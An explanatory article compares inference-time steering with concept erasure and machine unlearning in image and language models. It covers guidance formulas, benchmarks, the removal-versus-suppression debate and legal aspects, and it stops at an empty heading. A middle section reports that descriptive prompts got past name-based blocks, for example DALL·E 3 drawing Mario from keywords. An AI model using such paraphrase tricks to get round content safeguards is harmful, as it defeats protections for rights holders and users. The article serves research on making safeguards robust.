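# Steering Generative Models Away from Named Concepts, Compared with Unlearning

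## How image and language models generate, and where they can be steered

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new images or text. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes from an input. A model trained on captioned pictures from the web can often imitate a living painter or draw a film studio's character on request, and a language model trained on scientific text can answer questions about pathogens. Artists, rights holders and safety researchers may want a model to stop producing a particular style, character, object or subject, called the target concept, but otherwise work as before.

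Developers have two ways to keep a generative model from producing a named concept. Inference-time steering changes what the model produces while it runs and leaves the weights alone. The other way is to change the weights, by further training or direct editing, until the model stops producing the concept. Researchers call this concept erasure in image models and usually machine unlearning in language models. Both approaches belong to controllable generation, the wider set of methods that make a generative model's output have, or lack, a chosen property. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how image and language models generate, because each stage of generation offers a different place to intervene.

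### Diffusion models

Most research on concept erasure concerns diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from it in small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later systems adapted. During training, the procedure takes a clean image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise ε:

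x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

The coefficient ā_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the image is left. A neural network called the denoiser receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise that was added. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. In a text-to-image model, the denoiser also receives a prompt c. Its noise prediction is then written e(x,c), or e(x) when the prompt is empty.

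To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, it runs the denoiser to get a prediction, subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, and adds back a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but later samplers need far fewer. The image depends on all the steps together, so slight shifts in the prediction at each step can add up to a different image.

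Running a large network repeatedly on full-size images takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained a separate pair of networks in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). One compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and the other decodes the latent back into pixels. All the denoising happens on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion, the open model family on which researchers have tested many erasure methods, works this way.

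The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that converts each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. As *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes it, Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images so that a picture and its own caption receive similar vectors. Layers called cross-attention then connect these vectors to the image. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

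softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where the queries Q come from positions in the latent, the keys K and values V come from the prompt tokens, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each position compares its query with every token's key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes in the tokens' values in those proportions. A position where the bear is forming, for instance, will draw heavily on the token "bear". *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays these weights as one map per prompt word, showing which regions of the picture each word influences. The matrices that compute K and V are thus a narrow passage between language and image, and several erasure methods edit exactly those matrices.

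Newer models use a different architecture. Stable Diffusion 3, introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), places text and image tokens in one sequence and lets them attend to each other, with separate weights for the two kinds of token. Information flows both ways, whereas cross-attention feeds a fixed text representation into the image. The training target is also different. The network predicts a velocity, the direction of travel along a straight line between noise and data. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes the field as moving towards this design and names Flux, a model with 12 billion parameters, as a leading example. According to *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), many erasure methods built for the older architecture do not transfer directly to the new one, so a good result on an early Stable Diffusion model is, by itself,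 weak evidence that a method will work on a current system.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that merely receives a prompt tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed as a replacement for an earlier technique that needed a separately trained image classifier. At each step the sampler obtains two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

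e(x) + w(e(x,c) − e(x))

The weight w sets the strength. At 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, at 1 it uses the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond it. (Ho and Salimans set w to 0 at the prompted prediction, so their values are lower by one.) A single network can make both the prompted and unprompted predictions if some of its training examples had no captions. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) prepared GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, for this by training it further with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text.

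Why should the difference between two noise predictions point towards the prompt? The answer takes a little probability. A well-trained noise prediction is approximately −σ∇log p(x), where σ is the noise level and ∇log p(x) is the direction in which the noisy image x would become more probable. Predicted noise therefore points away from plausible images, and subtracting it moves the sample towards them. With a prompt, p(x|c) takes the place of p(x). Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

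e(x,c) − e(x) ≈ −σ∇[log p(x|c) − log p(x)] = −σ∇log p(c|x)

The last step uses Bayes' rule, and the term log p(c) drops out because it does not depend on the image. This leaves the gradient of an implicit classifier that scores how well the prompt c fits the image x. The sampler subtracts its noise prediction, so the minus sign cancels and the image moves towards states in which the prompt is easier to recognise. Negative guidance subtracts the direction of an unwanted concept instead of adding it.

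Ho and Salimans note that this derivation holds only for exact predictions. The outputs of real networks are unconstrained, so the difference between two of them is not in general the gradient of any classifier. Guidance works well in practice, but there is no mathematical guarantee that the guidance direction points only toward the concept.

It also doesn't provide a natural stopping point. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, show that in velocity-predicting models the guidance difference is proportional to the same classifier gradient. In one of their examples, the data form clusters on a circle of radius 1 and the prompt names one cluster. With w = 3, the first guided step aims at a point at radius 3, far outside the data. The implicit classifier doesn't prevent this, because its confidence keeps growing with distance even as the density of real data falls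 towards zero. Peng and Ma also show that guidance pulls neighbouring trajectories together wherever the prompt narrows the range of plausible images, which is how strong guidance reduces diversity. Both effects come from the signal that makes guidance useful, so a user who wants stronger guidance has to accept some distortion or limit the guidance adaptively, as Peng and Ma do.

Guidance uses what the model itself has learned about the prompt, which is convenient for adding a concept. But the model must still be able to represent a concept in order to compute the direction away from it.

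### Language models

A language model also generates in repeated steps, but each step adds one token, whereas a diffusion step removes noise from the whole image. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. The model converts every token of the text so far into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of almost all large language models, each layer mixes in information from other tokens, transforms the result and adds it to the vector that came in. The vectors passed from layer to layer are the model's activations. They exist only while the model runs and differ for every input, while the weights that produce them stay the same.

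After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token i with logit z_i has probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The system draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Lowering a token's logit makes that token less likely but does not rule it out, and the other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. For example, suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the first logit by 2 changes the probabilities to about 21%, 58% and 21%. If one of the other two tokens is a synonym of the penalised word, it also becomes more likely.

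Some image generators produce their output in the same way as language models. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it generates output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, and contrasted it with the diffusion model behind DALL·E. Guidance formulas for a denoiser cannot be applied unchanged to an autoregressive image generator, but methods that act on logits or activations have obvious counterparts there.

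### Where steering can act

The same few points of intervention recur in both kinds of model:

| Place | In a diffusion model | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reword the prompt, or alter the vectors from the text encoder | Add an instruction or other text to the context |
| Internal activations | Alter the vectors inside the attention layers | Add, subtract or rotate a direction in one or more layers |
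| Output | Alter the noise or velocity prediction at each step | Lower the logits of chosen tokens before sampling |
| Weights | Train further, or rewrite selected matrices | Train further on all or some of the weights |

Only the intervention in the last row changes the model itself. The others have to run again for every image or reply, and switching them off restores the model's original behavior exactly. Changing the weights takes computation once, after which the model needs no more computation than before and no extra code. The change also affects every later use of the model, including uses unrelated to the target concept, whereas an operator can switch steering on for only some requests.

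Commercial services add controls outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before generation and on the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models tested, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and the system displayed a violating image for 1.09%. In the sexual-content category, only 10.4% led to a safe image and the checks blocked 89.1%. A service can therefore have a low failure rate even if its model would often produce forbidden content without the checks, so these figures are poor evidence about what the weights contain.

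### The retrained model as a standard

Machine unlearning originally aimed to produce the model that would have existed without certain training data, which is a stricter aim than stopping an output. Someone might ask a developer to remove data because they are private or copyrighted. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim formally by dividing the training data into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The retrained model is a fresh model trained only on the retain set. An unlearning algorithm starts from the original model and succeeds to the extent that its result behaves like the retrained model. Researchers disagree about how much else the word "unlearning" should cover.

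A large model usually can't be compared with one retrained without the forget set, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors have no access to the data. In one family of methods, developers prepare for removal requests by splitting the data into parts and saving copies of the model during training. When a request arrives, they restart from a copy that was not trained on the forget set. This gives a real guarantee, but it can't be applied to a model whose training is already complete. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe a weaker working goal for language models: the model should no longer hold memorised content from the forget set and should preserve all other content.

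Targeting a concept adds a further complication because nobody can list every training example that contributed to "Van Gogh" or to virology. In practice, researchers write or collect examples related to the concept and treat them as the forget set. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, define the forget set more broadly as anything the model should not produce, whatever the prompt, including items that were never in the training data. They then ask whether the model avoids the known examples, whether it avoids unseen ones of the same kind, and whether its other answers match the original model's. A model could meet all three of these behavioural criteria and still differ internally from one trained without the data.

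### Measures and benchmarks

Experiments on image models usually report whether the target concept still appears and how other outputs changed. A concept detector is a classifier that checks finished images for the concept; NudeNet, which detects nudity, is a common choice. Attack success rate is the share of test prompts that still produce the target concept, so lower is better for the defender. Detector errors affect this rate, and it depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose.

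The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its caption, using the similarity of their CLIP vectors. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower value means a closer match. Esser and colleagues computed FID from CLIP features instead of the usual Inception network, which is one reason to check how each team computed it before comparing values across papers. As is typical, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, measure attack success on adversarial prompts, and CLIP score and FID on harmless captions. The harmless captions are needed because a model that produced a plain grey image for every request would do perfectly on the adversarial prompts.

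For language models, three benchmarks recur:

- TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can fine-tune one model on all of them and another on the retain set only, which makes the comparison with a retrained model affordable.
- WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. After successful unlearning, accuracy should fall towards the 25% that guessing among four options would give.
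- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Researchers use it to check that general knowledge has survived.

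## What it means to remove a concept and what it means to suppress it

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguished removal from suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* because researchers and policymakers had begun to call both "unlearning". They define removal as eliminating the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights. The surest way to do this is to retrain the model without that data. They define suppression as making some kind of content less likely to appear in the output, without guaranteeing that it never will.

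Besides steering, suppression in this sense includes changes to the system around the model, such as an output filter or a hidden instruction, and changes to the model itself through further training or editing. By this definition, most published unlearning methods for generative models are suppression, even those that alter every weight. Knowing whether a developer steered or edited a model is enough to locate the intervention, but not to determine whether the influence of the data is gone.

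### What a developer can remove

Bogen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information that someone might want a model to lose. Observed information is what the training examples literally contain, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information is what the model can derive from the examples. If one text has Carlos going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan in Philadelphia, the model may be able to work out where Carlos will be. Higher-order concepts, such as "Spiderman" or "how to synthesise a toxic molecule", are large combinations of observed and latent information. They admit that the line between the last two categories is somewhat arbitrary.

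Removal methods work only on observed information, such as the examples in a training dataset, because a developer can find and delete an example there but can't find it in the model's weights. A request to remove Spiderman therefore has no direct technical meaning until someone lists the images to delete, and people will disagree about which ones to include.

### Why neither one delivers the other

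Suppression can't replace removal, the argument goes, because it targets a model's outputs and leaves its training history unchanged. Outputs depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so the weights can hold information that a given test doesn't reveal. That information may appear under another prompt or affect outputs on other subjects. So if a law requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, it is not enough that the outputs don't reveal the data.

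This argument, based on how the methods work, establishes only that suppressed content is not guaranteed to stay suppressed. Researchers test how often it returns by rewording prompts and training the model further.

Suppression can differ from removal even when the model leaks none of the suppressed content. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, without permission, and later has to make it unlearn that data. The altered model might refuse every question in the dataset but still be better at mathematics in general because of the unauthorised data. A model retrained without the data would lack that advantage, which the paper calls a derived capability. A test that only checks for the original answers will miss it.

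The converse argument is that removal doesn't guarantee suppression, because generative models can produce things that no training example contains, which is what makes them useful. Deleting an example removes its contribution but not what the model learns from the remaining examples, which may include copies, imitations and related works. The prompt can also supply information missing from the weights. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records a developer has removed completely. The model has still learned from records of similar people, so a user who enters the person's address and demographic details may get an output that reveals something about that person's health.

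CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it is already the kind of model that unlearning methods try to imitate, one retrained without those images. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still draws a figure that could be judged substantially similar to Disney's. The likely source is people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World, shared under an open licence.

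CommonCanvas had seen Mickey Mouse, though only in licensed pictures, so the example doesn't show that a model can invent him from unrelated material. A developer could argue that the deletion should have gone further, but nothing in the data determines how much further. Deleting every official image of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes.

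### A concept and its name

Most erasure methods identify their target by a word or short phrase, but users can ask for the same thing in other ways. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested image models on 50 famous characters. Given a character's name, Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters. Given descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name, it still produced about 48%. These figures are rough because the detector that judged the images was right only 82.5% of the time, but leaving out the name evidently prevented only a minority of the characters from being generated. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to generate Mario.

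The same study shows that a safeguard can remove a name without removing the concept. DALL·E 3 blocked requests for Mario and Batman by name but drew both from descriptive keywords. The researchers also simulated the step in which DALL·E 3 rewrites users' prompts. The simulation turned the single word "Mario" into a request for a robust middle-aged man of Italian descent in a red shirt and blue overalls, with a bushy moustache and a red cap, which omitted the name but still described the character.

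Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, found a related effect inside the model. They mixed random noise into the text encoder's output for "a photo of Church". At a noise ratio of 0.3, an image classifier still ranked "church" in its top five guesses for 91% of the resulting pictures, and at 0.5 for 54%. Random noise doesn't correspond to any particular wording, so this is only indirect evidence about paraphrases. But it suggests that a concept occupies a region of the encoder's space and that its name is one point in that region. An erasure method trained on the name alone may change the model's response at that point and leave the surrounding region mostly unchanged.

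Whether such a gap counts as a failure depends on the definition of success. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a fairly narrow one. Let G be the altered model, F a classifier that names the concept in an image, and c* the target. They require

F(G(q)) ≠ c* for any prompt q that contains c*

The score is based on 40 images for each erased style, generated from a template that names the style. A model could get a perfect score and still imitate Van Gogh when a prompt describes his brushwork without naming him.

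The criteria of Liu and colleagues apply whatever the prompt, and their formal version makes this explicit:

g*(x) ≠ y_f for all x in X

Here g* is the altered model, y_f is a forbidden output, and X is the set of all possible inputs. The paper's example is a language model trained on bank records, which should not reveal a customer's income whether a user asks for it directly or asks for the income of "someone you know". Each forbidden output scores 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the model's accuracy is the average of these scores. A single prompt that elicits a forbidden output reduces that output's score to 0, so the definition includes robustness to wording.

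This criterion works better as an ideal than as a pass-or-fail test. Experiments can't cover every prompt, so they can show that a model fails the criterion but never that it meets it. Any useful language model would also fail the criterion if it were applied literally, since a user can type the forbidden sentence and ask the model to repeat it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, offer a more workable form. The developer first declares a set of ordinary prompts and the transformations, such as paraphrasing, under which suppression should still hold. A function h(x,y) then scores, from 0 to 1, how far output y shows the target when the prompt is x. The robust risk is the worst average score over the declared kinds of prompt:

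R_rob = sup_Π E[h(x,y)]

where x comes from a prompt distribution Π and y from the altered model. Unlearning succeeds if R_rob is at most some small number ε and other outputs stay close to the original. Suppose a character appears in 2% of images when the prompt names it and in 35% when the prompt describes it. The risk on ordinary prompts is 0.02, but the robust risk is 0.35. Much now depends on the developer's list, because leaving descriptions off it would bring the robust risk back down to 0.02.

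### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

The term "unlearning" spread quickly. In December 2024, a search by Bogen and colleagues found 810 papers on unlearning or model forgetting, 428 of them from that year. By then the term covered methods that had little in common except the aim of making a model stop doing something.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the original aim of matching the retrained model, with an exactly specified forget set and a stated tolerance. They propose names such as suppression, obfuscation, editing and refusal for the rest. They regard inference-time methods as external filters because the weights don't change. Bogen and colleagues similarly write that output suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and more closely resembles alignment, the practice of making a model behave as its developers intend.

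Others use "unlearning" much more broadly. Qiu and colleagues have a category called "inference-time unlearning", which includes instructions in the prompt, filters on the reply and adjustments to the logits. They acknowledge that the field has no consistent definition. Some researchers only want the model to avoid the forgotten content, some want it to reply "I don't know", and others want it to reply as the retrained model would.

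Feng and colleagues reject the retrained model as the standard for generative models because similarity to its weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the target out of the output, and because a target can persist through paraphrases and associations after the exact memorised fragments have disappeared. They instead define unlearning by its effect on the distribution of outputs, so a change to the prompt or the decoding step counts as unlearning on the same terms as a change to the weights.

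*SoK*, a survey of language-model methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), takes an intermediate position. It uses one word for both removal and suppression but sorts methods by intention. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training objective on the forget set, counts as removal-intended. Methods that push internal activations towards random vectors count as suppression-intended, even when they do this by changing weights. The trouble with this scheme is that intention isn't a property of the finished model. Ren and colleagues discuss findings that many removal-intended methods may behave like suppression in practice.

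For image models, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) treats concept erasure and machine unlearning as fundamentally different. Erasure suppresses a semantic concept, while unlearning eliminates the influence of particular training samples. This is a sound distinction between aims, but the survey doesn't use the terms consistently. One caption calls a model after concept erasure "the unlearned model". The survey also describes erasure as suppression at inference time, although many of the methods it covers fine-tune the weights.

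The dispute is partly about terminology, but the choice of word affects which experiments people run. If unlearning means not giving the answer, a model that refuses everything scores very well. A retrained model might score worse on the same test, because it would still get some answers partly right from other sources. Yoon and colleagues give this as their main reason for caring about terminology. In their view, the WMDP benchmark measures whether a capability is suppressed, not whether the model matches a retrained one.

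They also concede that refusing to answer is often sufficient when the danger is that a model will expose information. They accept that a retrained model may be the wrong goal, since it may make up false answers about what it no longer knows, or give correct ones because the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data. An artist who objects to imitations gains little from a model that was retrained without her paintings but still imitates them. Someone who never agreed to the use of his data may not care what the model outputs. Neither retraining the model nor suppressing its outputs serves both people, which is a good reason to treat removal and suppression as separate aims.

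Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if it is qualified, as in "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning", and if each kind of claim has its own kind of evidence. This seems the most practical compromise, since people are unlikely to stop using the word broadly.

### Hard cases

A company might run an image model on its own servers and add the same negative prompt to every request. Feng and colleagues could count this as unlearning if the unwanted concept appears rarely enough in the outputs and other images change little. Yoon and colleagues clearly would not. A customer who can't access the weights or the negative prompt has no practical reason to care which definition is right. But anyone who obtains the weights has the original model, which can still generate the unwanted concept.

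A detachable adapter is harder to classify. This is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. Qiu and colleagues note that deactivating it can bring the unlearned content back, and Ren and colleagues list such add-on modules under suppression. But one common type, the low-rank adapter, adds the product of two small matrices to an existing weight matrix:

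W′ = W + BA

The developer can do this addition once and distribute only W′. Nobody can then switch the adapter off, and the weights have changed permanently, but the outputs are the same as with the separate adapter. If the model with a separate adapter was a case of suppression, it is hard to see how a matrix addition could turn it into removal. The addition only makes the effect harder to undo. A change in the weights is therefore poor evidence of removal by itself. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make the same point about weight changes in general.

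Some fine-tuning only redirects. Pham and colleagues describe a common recipe in which the developer chooses a neutral anchor concept c_a for the target c_e, for example "painting" for "Van Gogh", and a set of concepts c_p to preserve. With e for the original model's noise prediction and e′ for the altered one's, training minimises

‖e′(x,c_e) − e(x,c_a)‖² + ‖e′(x,c_p) − e(x,c_p)‖²

The first term trains the model to respond to the target's name as it used to respond to the anchor. The second keeps its other responses steady. Neither term uses the images from which the model learned the concept. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings to treat his name as a synonym for "painting", so even perfect training on these terms would not reproduce the retrained model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model also loses the ability to draw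 the target or merely avoids drawing it.

A prompt can also rebuild a concept from parts that nobody asked to remove. A model trained without any pictures of Mario would still be able to draw moustaches, red caps and overalls, and a detailed enough description could combine them into Mario. This model would fail the "for any prompt" criterion but meet the retrained-model standard, because it was trained without the concept. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but that removing it from a model would be far too broad. For concepts made of ordinary parts, the "for any prompt" criterion can conflict directly with keeping the model useful.

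A filter that blocks images of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, most likely because its developers trained it on pictures of him. A company that removed every such picture from the generator's training data might still need a collection of them for the filter. The service as a whole may therefore have to retain a concept that its generator lacks. Bogen and colleagues cite a precedent from Facebook, which once asked users to upload intimate images they didn't want others to share so that it could identify and remove copies. Xu and colleagues use "system-level unlearning" for removal that covers every component a request applies to, including search indexes, caches and stored memories. A request with that scope could also cover the filter's data, and granting it might disable the filter.

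### Copyright and data deletion

Under US copyright law, a generated image may infringe if it is substantially similar to a protected work, so an owner who objects to such images mainly needs suppression. He et al. (2024) reported that at least one lawsuit had already led to damages over generated characters. But courts judge similarity case by case, and no program can calculate it. A filter broad enough to catch every infringing image of Mickey Mouse would also block parodies and other lawful uses.

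CommonCanvas shows that removal doesn't settle the matter either. A developer might argue in court that if a model retrained without the plaintiff's work still produces similar images, the work can't have caused them. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because copies or imitations of the work may remain in the training data, and because two models trained on the same data can give quite different outputs for the same prompt.

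Removal suits legal duties to delete data better than suppression does. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Unlearning papers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but lawyers are still debating the point. If a person's complaint is that a company used their data without consent, suppressing outputs may not address it at all. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, which leaves little time to retrain a large model for each request. Some laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort.

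European law also has a precedent for suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should stop showing certain links in the versions of its search engine for member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest parallel to this ruling. They expect authorities to judge it by whether the effort was reasonable, including how hard it is to extract the suppressed information. Enforcement against AI companies offers little guidance so far. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but according to Xu and colleagues a court later overturned the decision.

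Hazardous knowledge is different again, because usually no individual is asking for their data back. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough in this case, while data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. This division is reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Once the weights are public, users can discard any safeguard outside the weights, and suppression has to survive whatever they do to the model.

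## Steering image generation away from a concept

Telling an image model in the prompt to leave something out often fails. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2025) describes asking Stable Diffusion for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache" and almost always getting a man with one. The text encoder handles negation poorly, so naming the moustache tends to add it. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) notes that asking for a scientist who isn't wearing glasses can produce glasses more often than just asking for a scientist. Image tools therefore offer a separate field for a negative prompt, which names what to leave out. At each step, the sampler computes the direction towards that text and moves the opposite way.

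### Negative guidance and its weight

Let n be the negative prompt. As in classifier-free guidance, the difference e(x,n) − e(x) points towards the concept that n names. Negative guidance subtracts k times this difference from the prompted prediction:

e(x,c) − k(e(x,n) − e(x))

By the same derivation as for ordinary guidance, the difference is approximately −σ∇log p(n|x), so the whole expression is approximately

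−σ∇[log p(x|c) − k log p(n|x)]

The sampler therefore favours images with a high value of p(x|c)/p(n|x)^k. These images fit the prompt, and the negative prompt is hard to recognise in them.

A real noise prediction contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first stands for wanted content and the second for the unwanted concept. The unprompted prediction e(x) is (0, 0). The user's prompt gives (1.0, 0.6), which includes some of the unwanted concept, and the negative prompt gives (0.2, 1.0). With k = 0.6, the result is (0.88, 0), which removes the unwanted part and slightly reduces the wanted part. With k = 1.5, the result is (0.7, −0.9). This overshoots, because the prediction now points away from the concept more strongly than the prompt pointed towards it.

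A fixed weight distorts images that would never have contained the unwanted concept. For example, if the prediction for an unrelated prompt is (1.0, 0), k = 0.6 changes it to (0.88, −0.6), even though it needed no correction.

Sampling according to the ratio p(x|c)/p(n|x)^k keeps steering images away from a concept that is already absent. If one image has a 1% chance of containing the concept and another has a 0.01% chance, both almost certainly lack it, but with k = 0.6 the ratio still favours the second by a factor of about 16. Koulischer and colleagues point out that the ratio may not define a proper probability distribution, because it grows without limit as p(n|x) approaches zero.

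In practice, most software doesn't use this formula. It puts the negative prompt in place of the unprompted term in classifier-free guidance:

e(x,n) + w(e(x,c) − e(x,n))

Rearranging the terms gives

e(x) + w(e(x,c) − e(x)) − (w − 1)(e(x,n) − e(x))

This combines ordinary guidance at weight w with negative guidance at k = w − 1. The substitution needs two predictions per step instead of three, but a single number controls both how closely the image follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids the concept. In the example, w = 2.5 cancels the unwanted part exactly and gives (2.2, 0). At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the result is (6.2, −2.0). A user who raises w to get a more faithful picture also strengthens the negative prompt, whether or not that is needed.

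### When negative prompts take effect

Negative prompts were widely used before anyone had studied closely how they work. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked each word's cross-attention map across 30 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2. Attention for "glasses" settled on the head of the woman in the image within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt.

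Ban and colleagues attribute the delay to how the sampler combines the two prompts. The network processes them separately, and their predictions interact only when the sampler subtracts one from the other. The negative prompt can't target the area where glasses would go until the ordinary prompt has produced a face. Across ten prompt pairs and ten random seeds, the relative strength of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, while that of adjectives levelled off at about step 10.

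Once attention for the negative prompt reaches the right region, the prompt seems to cancel the object. Both predictions contain the object in the same place, so subtracting one from the other removes it. In one successful case, attention for "potted plant" reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, this happened only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and the negative prompt changed little except fine details.

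Starting a negative prompt early can also add the object it was meant to remove. Ban and colleagues found prompts that produced no glasses by themselves but did produce them when "glasses" was a negative prompt for only the first three steps. They call this reverse activation. They explain that subtracting a shape from an even background leaves a trace of that shape, and the ordinary prediction then moves back towards the object. Predictions at neighbouring steps also have a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% for most of the process, so if the negative prompt stops after a few steps, the movement towards the object continues unopposed.

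Based on these findings, they applied the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets, with the vision-language model GPT-4V as the judge. The shorter schedule kept about 85% of the removal success of a negative prompt applied at every step, and its picture was closer to the original in about 83% of comparisons. Neither schedule was reliable, as average removal rates were between 54% and 63%. The shorter schedule is probably a good choice for someone who wants to take a lamp out of a picture, but it is a worse one for a safeguard, where each missed removal matters more than a changed background.

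### Setting the weight automatically

A better rule would steer strongly when the concept is appearing and otherwise do nothing. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write its correction as

ê − γ ⊙ (e(x,h) − e(x))

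Here ê is the ordinary guided prediction and h is text describing unsafe content. γ replaces the single number k with a separate weight for each element of the latent, and ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication. The weights take effect only where the prompted prediction resembles the unsafe one, so the correction can be local. But the rule for setting them is a heuristic, and Koulischer and colleagues note that it doesn't explicitly account for the stage of denoising.

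Their own method, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), starts from the distribution that a sampler should aim for if it has to avoid n:

p(x)(1 − p(n|x))

This solves the earlier problem of the two harmless images. The factor 1 − p(n|x) is 0.99 for one and 0.9999 for the other, so there is almost no reason to prefer either. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

∇log(1 − p(n|x)) = −[p(n|x)/(1 − p(n|x))] ∇log p(n|x)

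The right-hand side is negative guidance with a weight that depends on the image. The constant k becomes λ times the odds that the image contains the concept, p(n|x)/(1 − p(n|x)). With λ = 1, a probability of 1% gives a weight of about 0.01, 50% gives 1, and 90% gives 9.

DNG estimates the probability without a separate classifier. It starts with a low prior and updates it after each denoising step by comparing the new noisy image with two predictions of that image, one made with the negative prompt and one without. The probability rises if the image is closer to the prediction made with the negative prompt, and otherwise falls, often sharply.

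In a one-dimensional example with known exact probabilities, DNG reproduced the desired distribution, while fixed negative guidance failed completely. Koulischer and colleagues then steered a model that generates small photographs away from single classes, such as aeroplanes or cats. When few forbidden images got through, DNG preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion for all four classes they report.

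The evidence for DNG in text-to-image models is thinner. The researchers tested five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "An English breakfast", which usually brings eggs. With "Eggs, sausages" as the negative prompt, DNG changed the picture about as much as ordinary negative prompting did. With "View of skyline", DNG left the breakfast almost unchanged, whereas ordinary negative prompting altered it unnecessarily. This confirms that DNG's weight can fall to almost zero when the negative prompt is irrelevant. However, the researchers measured only how much each picture changed, and acknowledge that they should also have used an object classifier to check whether the eggs were gone.

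Choi and colleagues criticise the use of odds because a small error near a probability of 1 greatly changes the weight. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, but 99.9% gives 999. In their tests on open-ended prompts, however, the estimated probability rarely came near 1, and DNG did almost nothing until they adjusted its settings.

#### Concept Removal Guidance

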